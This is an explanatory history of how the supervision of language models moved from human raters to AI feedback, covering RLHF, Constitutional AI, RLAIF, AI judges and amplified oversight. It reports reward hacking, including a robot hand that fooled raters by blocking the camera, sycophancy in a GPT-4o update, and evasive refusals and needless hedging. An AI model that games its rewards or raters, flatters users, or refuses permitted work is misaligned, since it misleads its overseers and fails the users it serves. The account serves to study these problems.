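# How supervision of language models shifted from human raters to AI feedback, 2017–2025

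## How did human raters come to supervise language models?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. They then train it further on judgements of which outputs are good. At first these judgements came from human raters, usually paid contractors, who compared or scored the model's outputs. From late 2022 a growing share came from other AI models, and later from programs that check an answer against a known result or a set of tests.

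Human raters came to supervise language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system called the policy tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. RLHF took its modern form in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. In January 2022, models trained with human feedback became the default in OpenAI's commercial language service.

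### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. Even a video game's built-in score can reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The policy steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the policy scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Anyone watching could have seen within seconds that the boat wasn't racing properly, but it is much harder to write a formula for racing properly, cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

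Researchers had two obvious ways around the problem. One was to have a person demonstrate the task and train the system to imitate it, but this fails when no person can perform the task, such as controlling a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like ours. The other was to have a person score everything the system did, but reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, so this would take far too much human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the second option practical. They asked people for a small number of judgements, trained a separate neural network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as rewards. Others had tried the idea on small problems, and the 2017 paper's main advance was to apply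 it at a larger scale.

### The 2017 method

The procedure is a loop. The policy acts in its environment, at first more or less at random. The software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recording and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model is then adjusted to fit all the choices collected so far. Training on the reward model's scores changes the policy's behaviour, which supplies new clips. All these processes run at the same time.

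To get from choices to scores, the method needs an assumption about how the two are related. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Call the sum for the first clip R₁ and the sum for the second R₂. Then

P(rater prefers the first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the second, in which case the adjustment pulls the two sums towards each other or reverses their order. Chess rating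 systems likewise use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

Sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences between rewards, not their absolute level. Liu, Shi and Sun note this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey that still treats this model as the standard starting point. The 2017 team also allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

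The researchers asked raters to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people compared clips much more consistently. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the true numerical rewards, which varied too widely in scale to predict easily.

### What a few hours of human time could buy

The raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about each task and took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. For the Atari games, they first played for five minutes and were then told to choose the clip "in which better things happen". For the robots, the researchers defined "better", so even in this first experiment the raters were partly applying a standard that someone else had written. The simulated robot Hopper, for example, should above all move its centre to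 the right, with height as the tie-breaker.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the new method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 700 comparisons per task, though it had no access to the true reward that ordinary reinforcement learning used. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient compared with error-free answers computed from the true reward. On one task they did better, because the raters were told to favour a robot that stood upright. The seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy beat its conventionally trained counterpart. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

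In the most persuasive result, Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward existed. The training used about 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

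Labels were cheap but already cost more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. But in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task was still too many for real-world problems. Both views are reasonable, since the $36 estimate depends on a rater being able to judge in a few seconds, which few tasks outside video games allow.

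### Two ways to fail

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. As a policy changes during training, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model's estimates are unreliable. If those estimates are too high, training pushes the policy toward those situations. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. The 2017 remedy was to keep collecting human feedback throughout training. In 2025, DeepSeek still gave reward hacking as a reason for avoiding reward models when training the reasoning of its R1 model.

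That remedy would not have helped with a second failure, which OpenAI described in its post. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked like a successful grasp, and the raters approved. Unlike in Pong, where the reward model had too few human judgements, the judgements here were wrong, so more of them would have reinforced the behaviour. The researchers saw what the raters had missed and added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

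The 2017 work needed only non-expert human raters, who spent a few seconds on each judgment, but they had to keep rating for as long as the policy was still learning.

### From robots to summaries

Language made the raters' job harder. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF took its methods from control problems, where success is clearly defined, and applied them to text, where quality is often hard to define. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in an early attempt in 2019. Their raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and they liked the resulting model more than the researchers did.

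Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by managing the raters more closely. The OpenAI team gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. They did so 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% at which the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model and trained a policy on its scores. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size). For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained policies did better partly because they wrote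 longer summaries, but most of their advantage remained after a correction for length.

The team also adopted a safeguard from earlier work on dialogue systems. The reward included a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word choices drift from those of the model it started from. This keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When the researchers weakened the penalty, summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

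The comparisons were expensive, taking thousands of hours of raters' time, up from five hours in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues were already considering tasks that people cannot easily judge, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge them.

### InstructGPT

The next project applied the method to almost any customer request. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write fluently but often failed to follow instructions or produced fabricated or offensive text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

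They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a test with four parts:

- how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs
- how well they answered a set of delicate prompts themselves
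- for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech

The team used the last part as a substitute for demographic selection, which it could not legally use. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third. Nineteen of the contractors later answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters of these respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

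Training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied | What the step produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written example of a good answer | a first version of the policy |
| Reward modelling | about 33,000 | a ranking of four to nine model outputs per prompt | a reward model with 6 billion parameters |
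| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | no labels | the final policy |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. For this step, the contractors wrote the answers and most of the prompts. In the second step, ranking outputs saved time because a ranking of four contains six preference pairs (two outputs for the same prompt, with the better one labeled), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model learned from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gave each whole answer one score instead of summing scores over a clip. In the third step, the policy answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the policy trained on the scores, again with a KL penalty. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

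The researchers could have repeated the second and third steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons as the policy improved, an approach the Pong result supported. In practice, most of the comparisons involved outputs from the first step's models, and only some involved outputs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty partly replaced the continuous human feedback used in 2017.

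Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it usually followed harmful instructions because the contractors who labelled the training data had been told to prioritise helpfulness.

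Contractors also did the main evaluation, so the model might have merely learned the preferences of its own judges. To test this, the team hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. This result is only partly reassuring, because the second group came from the same two suppliers, and agreement between contractors is little evidence of what other people would prefer.

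The researchers' instructions also affected the model's answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling contractors to reward answers that expressed uncertainty.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) states explicitly that RLHF had aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to broader human values. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money most comparisons were given to a single rater, so many disagreements went undetected. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. Customers determined which prompts the model was given, and the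 first people on the waiting list for the service had been OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in the company's programming interface, repeated the warning that this process did not guarantee alignment with any wider group.

The 2017 team wanted feedback from anyone who could watch two clips. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a screened and trained team in daily contact with the researchers, and they kept it small to make that contact easier. They accepted that such a group could not represent everyone the model would affect. They also wrote that having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive, but they were encouraged by signs that InstructGPT followed instructions in areas where it had received almost no human feedback, such as code and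 languages other than English.

Even in RLHF, people judged only a fraction of what the models produced. In 2017 the raters saw less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, while the reward model scored all of it. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 outputs to train a single reward model. That model then scored 256,000 answers while each policy was trained, or at least 768,000 across the three sizes OpenAI built. The contractors still supplied the labels used to train the reward model, but before the end of 2022 Anthropic had given some of that work to a model too, using a method it called Constitutional AI.

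## How did AI models take over the labelling?

Anthropic replaced human labels partly because they had made an assistant evasive. The company had used RLHF to train the assistant to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers hired through online platforms compared its replies, and when a request was harmful, they favoured evasive ones. The assistant learned to say "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

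Under RLHF, correcting such a fault means collecting new labels, typically tens of thousands, and nobody can read that many to work out what standard they set together. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the labels for harmlessness with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model applies when it criticises or compares outputs. The researchers could change the standard by editing the list.

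### Constitutional AI step by step

The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, and which therefore usually complies with harmful requests. The researchers gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

In the paper's example, a user asks for help to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a pre-written request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second request, to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises strongly against the hack and mentions possible legal trouble. The team repeated this cycle four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.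 They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh model on the prompts and revised replies, leaving out the criticisms and adding ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism step made no noticeable difference. The team kept it because it might show people how the model reasoned, though a criticism shows little about that if it is wrong and the revision doesn't depend on it.

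In the second stage, a model compares answers in place of a human rater. The fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice. A separate labelling model reads the conversation, the two answers and a principle drawn from another list of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability the labelling model gives each answer, so it can record a 70/30 preference as well as a firm choice. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers fitted a reward model to about 183,000 of these AI comparisons, mixed with about 135,000 human ones, and trained the policy on its scores as in RLHF. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

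The human comparisons in that mixture were all about helpfulness. The principles, which numbered on the order of ten, replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the models what to do.

Crowdworkers still judged the results, in more than 18,000 comparisons. They found the RLAIF policy more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison was not quite even. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the human labels used to train the other policy predated that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a new standard cheaply, and weaker evidence that it labels better than people given the same standard.

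Reward hacking still occurred with AI labels. After too much training, the model became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Bai and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", not to remove it entirely. They wanted people to provide a small amount of careful oversight instead of many quick labels. They had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have not properly tested or observed. But they expected that developers could eventually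 do without human helpfulness labels too.

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas its predecessor listed separate principles. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. People wrote most of it and consulted outside experts, but "several Claude models" are also listed as authors.

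### A direct test against human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), first reported in 2023. They took preference pairs that people had already labelled, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels.

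The policies and reward models came from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, and a much larger version did the labelling. The team gave the labelling model each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the two results because the model tended to favour responses in one position. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had collected the human labels for the summaries, and the labels for both dialogue tasks came from Anthropic. The baseline was a model with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

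New human evaluators ranked the summaries and the helpful replies, and marked each reply in the third task as harmless or harmful. Three evaluators judged each example.

| What the evaluators judged | RLAIF | RLHF | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | – |
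| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

RLAIF and RLHF did not differ by a statistically significant amount on the first two tasks, where evaluators preferred RLAIF in 50% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons. RLAIF was clearly better on harmlessness. Longer outputs account for much of the apparent gain in summaries, but length inflated the results of both methods about equally.

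The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. For helpful dialogue, the AI-trained reward model matched 68% of held-out human labels, while the human-trained one matched 76%. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how good the resulting policy will be. The held-out labels also came from the same collection as the human training labels, which gave the human-trained reward model an advantage.

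The Google paper "RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, making AI labelling over ten times cheaper. The estimate is based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, its leading model at the time, and the rates of Google's annotation service. It leaves out costs such as training human annotators.

Combining human and AI labels brought no gain. On summaries, a policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The team tested only one way of combining the labels, on one task, and suggested others, such as training on AI labels first and then asking people to compare the improved policy's outputs.

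The researchers also tested direct RLAIF, which removes the reward model. During training, the labelling model rates each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10, and that rating becomes the reward. Evaluators preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time and its helpful replies 66% of the time, even though the labelling model was now as small as the policy.

Lee and colleagues warned that AI labels could pass on the labelling model's biases and amplify them. They thought trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

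### Labels for everyone

Few academic groups could afford RLHF until AI models made labels cheap. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made 13 simulated raters by varying the commercial model and the prompt, so that researchers could try out training methods before paying people. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

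The team included errors in the simulated labels to reproduce an effect they saw with human labels. When they trained on human labels, pushing a policy too hard towards high reward-model scores eventually made it worse, as Stiennon and colleagues had also found. The error-prone simulated raters reproduced this decline, but a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt did not, and would have misled researchers about how long to train. Training methods ranked almost exactly the same in the simulation as they did with human raters.

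The simulated labels worked less well for training a model that people would use. When crowdworkers compared several policies with an older OpenAI model, they preferred the policy trained on human labels 55% of the time, the one trained on consistent GPT-4 labels 50%, and the one trained on the error-prone simulated labels 43%, about the same as before any preference training (44%). This seems to conflict with the tie that Lee and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that AlpacaFarm used the same pool of 16 crowdworkers for labelling and evaluation, so the policy trained on human labels had learned its evaluators' preferences. Google's experiment, by contrast, used human labels from people who had worked on other companies' projects.

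Others did want to train finished models on AI labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, assembled 63,967 prompts from public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The team showed it all four answers together so that it would apply one standard to them, and required it to give reasons for its scores. This produced about 340,000 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set the team listed. Preference data is called synthetic when models supply the labels, and often the prompts and answers as well.

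A 13-billion-parameter policy trained with this data beat its rivals in an average of 70% of comparisons on three tests, up from 53% before training. But GPT-4 also judged those comparisons, and a policy trained on GPT-4's preferences ought to do well when GPT-4 is the judge. The team had students check a sample, and they put the average win rate at 64%, close to GPT-4's 67%. But the students' figure was 15 points lower than GPT-4's on one test and 11 points higher on another. Cui and colleagues nevertheless believed that AI feedback would become a reliable source of oversight for future AI.

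By 2024, a large company could build most of its fine-tuning data this way. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter model that used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples after its initial training on text. Models generated over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. About 10,000 of the human examples were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the other 10,000 or so were preference annotations used to train a reward model.

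NVIDIA used those 10,000 annotations to train a reward model, which let a small number of human judgements influence a much larger set of training data. At first, NVIDIA had prompted a language model to choose the better of two synthetic answers. On a standard test's hard cases, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, this approach was right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. NVIDIA therefore switched to the reward model, which ranked most of the pairs in a final training set of 300,000.

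### Was it only imitation?

When GPT-4 labels the outputs of a much weaker model, the weaker model may only be learning to resemble GPT-4. If so, training it to copy answers written by GPT-4 would be a simpler way to get the same result.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI preference labels were only making up for poor examples in supervised fine-tuning. Popular open projects did their fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and then took their preference labels from GPT-4. The paper compared two recipes using the same set of prompts and several families of open models. The usual recipe used GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, then GPT-4's preferences for the rest. The alternative used only supervised fine-tuning, on GPT-4's answers to all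 the prompts.

The usual recipe beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the usual recipe for every model tested, and the same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's preferences to training on GPT-4's answers did not significantly improve performance. The model that supplied the preferences also judged the results, so the test, if anything, favoured AI feedback, which makes the finding hard to dismiss.

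Sharma and colleagues cautioned against extending it to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is much of the reason for collecting human preferences. For a language model, comparing may take more work than writing, because it means reading several long answers.

The objection is strong against projects that use GPT-4's judgement to improve a small model, but weaker where no stronger model is involved. In Google's experiment, training with a labelling model the same size as the policy still produced summaries that people preferred to the baseline's 68% of the time. In the helpful-dialogue test of direct RLAIF, the labelling model and the starting policy were the same model. NVIDIA also reported that a model trained on data from Mixtral, a smaller open model, surpassed Mixtral by a significant margin. But NVIDIA's model was already stronger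 than Mixtral before this training, so the synthetic data probably drew out abilities it already had.

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, arguing that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. A reward model fitted to human preferences may be limited by how well people perform, and it stays fixed while the model being trained improves. They instead had one model both answer prompts and judge the answers, so that its judging could improve along with its answers.

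"Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that needs no separate reward model. The improved model then produced the next round of pairs.

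Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 10% to 15% and then 20%. Its scores also agreed with human rankings more often, on 82% of pairs, up from 79%. The second result is more interesting because the model had received no further training in grading. But its answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. Its mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues thought the method mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and they expected the gains to level off in practice. The experiment also could not show that the feedback had become superhuman, because the researchers measured its quality by agreement with people.

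Most of the models that did the labelling had also learned from human feedback. GPT-4, which produced UltraFeedback's scores, had gone through RLHF. So had the version of Llama 2 that wrote new prompts for the self-rewarding model, and Llama 2's developers had collected over a million human annotations. Counting the human labels in any one of these projects therefore understates how much it relied on human judgement. The earliest experiments were partial exceptions. Google's labelling model had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. The model that Anthropic normally used for comparisons had only its initial training on text, although the answers it compared came from a model trained on an RLHF model's revisions.

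## How well do AI judges match human raters, and what do people still add?

Several of the projects that trained on AI labels also used a model to evaluate whether the training had worked. Researchers call a language model that compares or scores outputs an AI judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. The practice gained acceptance in 2023, when a group of university researchers showed that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

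*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The team also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, its website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer.

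On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, it agreed with visitors 87% of the time. These figures leave out ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. On MT-Bench, this removed over a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with experts at least as often as they agreed with each other, but the rates for first-turn answers were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

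The average also depends on which models were compared. The six ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model with no training in following instructions. GPT-4 agreed with people almost every time when two models were far apart in quality, but only about 70% of the time when they were close. Close comparisons matter most for training, because both answers in a preference pair often come from the same model.

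### The faults of the first judges

Zheng and colleagues measured several faults in models that are now long out of date. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 46%. Anthropic's Claude v1 did so in 24%, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart.

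The weaker AI judges usually preferred longer answers even when the extra text added no information. Researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The researchers also tested whether judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, but there were too few data to tell whether it was biased.

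When grading math, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It sometimes did so even on problems it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. This method only helps with problems the judge can already solve, because the judge writes the reference itself.

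An AI judge can score consistently and still match human raters poorly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small open models as judges. They gave an answer the same score three times in a row in 92% and 97% of cases, but their scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.34 and 0.28).

### When approval misleads

Agreement with people is useful only where people are right, and most MT-Bench questions had no reference answer to check this against. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgement. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes, or its fluent explanations may have persuaded them whether or not it was right.

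In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Many people liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

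Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

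An AI judge that predicted those users' votes perfectly would have approved the update too. But the only warning before launch also came from people, testers who had spent a long time with the model and knew OpenAI's written standard for its behaviour. A user's thumbs-up may reflect only brief pleasure. A high agreement rate therefore means little unless we know whose judgements the AI judge is matching and how carefully those people made them.

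### Giving people the cases the AI finds hard

Facts are easier to judge than tone because a careful check can usually settle them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used fact-checking to study complementarity, which means combining human and AI judgements to get a better result than either gives alone. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. They scored both people and AI against labels from high-quality human raters, so "correct" still meant agreeing with careful people.

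The AI judge splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It repeats this process 50 times. The most common verdict becomes its answer, and the share of valid runs that reached it becomes its confidence. For example, if 30 of 50 valid runs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 60%. The 475 human raters were recruited through the online platform Prolific and screened for general competence, but not for fact-checking skill.

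The AI was more accurate overall, but not on the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore kept its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters. This left 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to the human raters.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
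| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with the 280 sent to people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Sending the 280 sentences to people added only 1.6 points overall, because people were 10.8 points better on just 15% of the sentences. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which is not true of every AI judge. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it reported results on, so the gain on new material could be smaller.

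The result is still notable because, as Jain and colleagues point out, teams of people and AI often do worse than one of them would alone, and people find it especially hard to add anything when the AI is the better judge. People who rated every sentence with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone. They added value only after the researchers had picked out the cases where the AI was weak.

### Showing people the AI's work

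The last row of the table comes from a second idea, giving the raters an AI assistant. This is a form of amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI systems, even ones more capable than those people. It was not obvious that this would work, because the assistant was less accurate on these sentences than the raters were.

The team ran ten experiments with about 70 raters each. One group worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time on average. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, which was the only statistically significant improvement.

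Showing raters more of the AI's work made them rely on it too much. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also led to over-reliance, even though the instructions warned that the AI could be mistaken. The quotations alone helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

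The researchers also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but gave no benefit. The debate put twice as much text on the screen as any other version, and the raters may have ignored it.

For the 91.3% result, Jain and colleagues ran a larger round with the search results and quotations and again took majority votes. Some of the gain over the first round's unaided ratings may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the larger round. The researchers acknowledge this, and their next experiment makes it more plausible.

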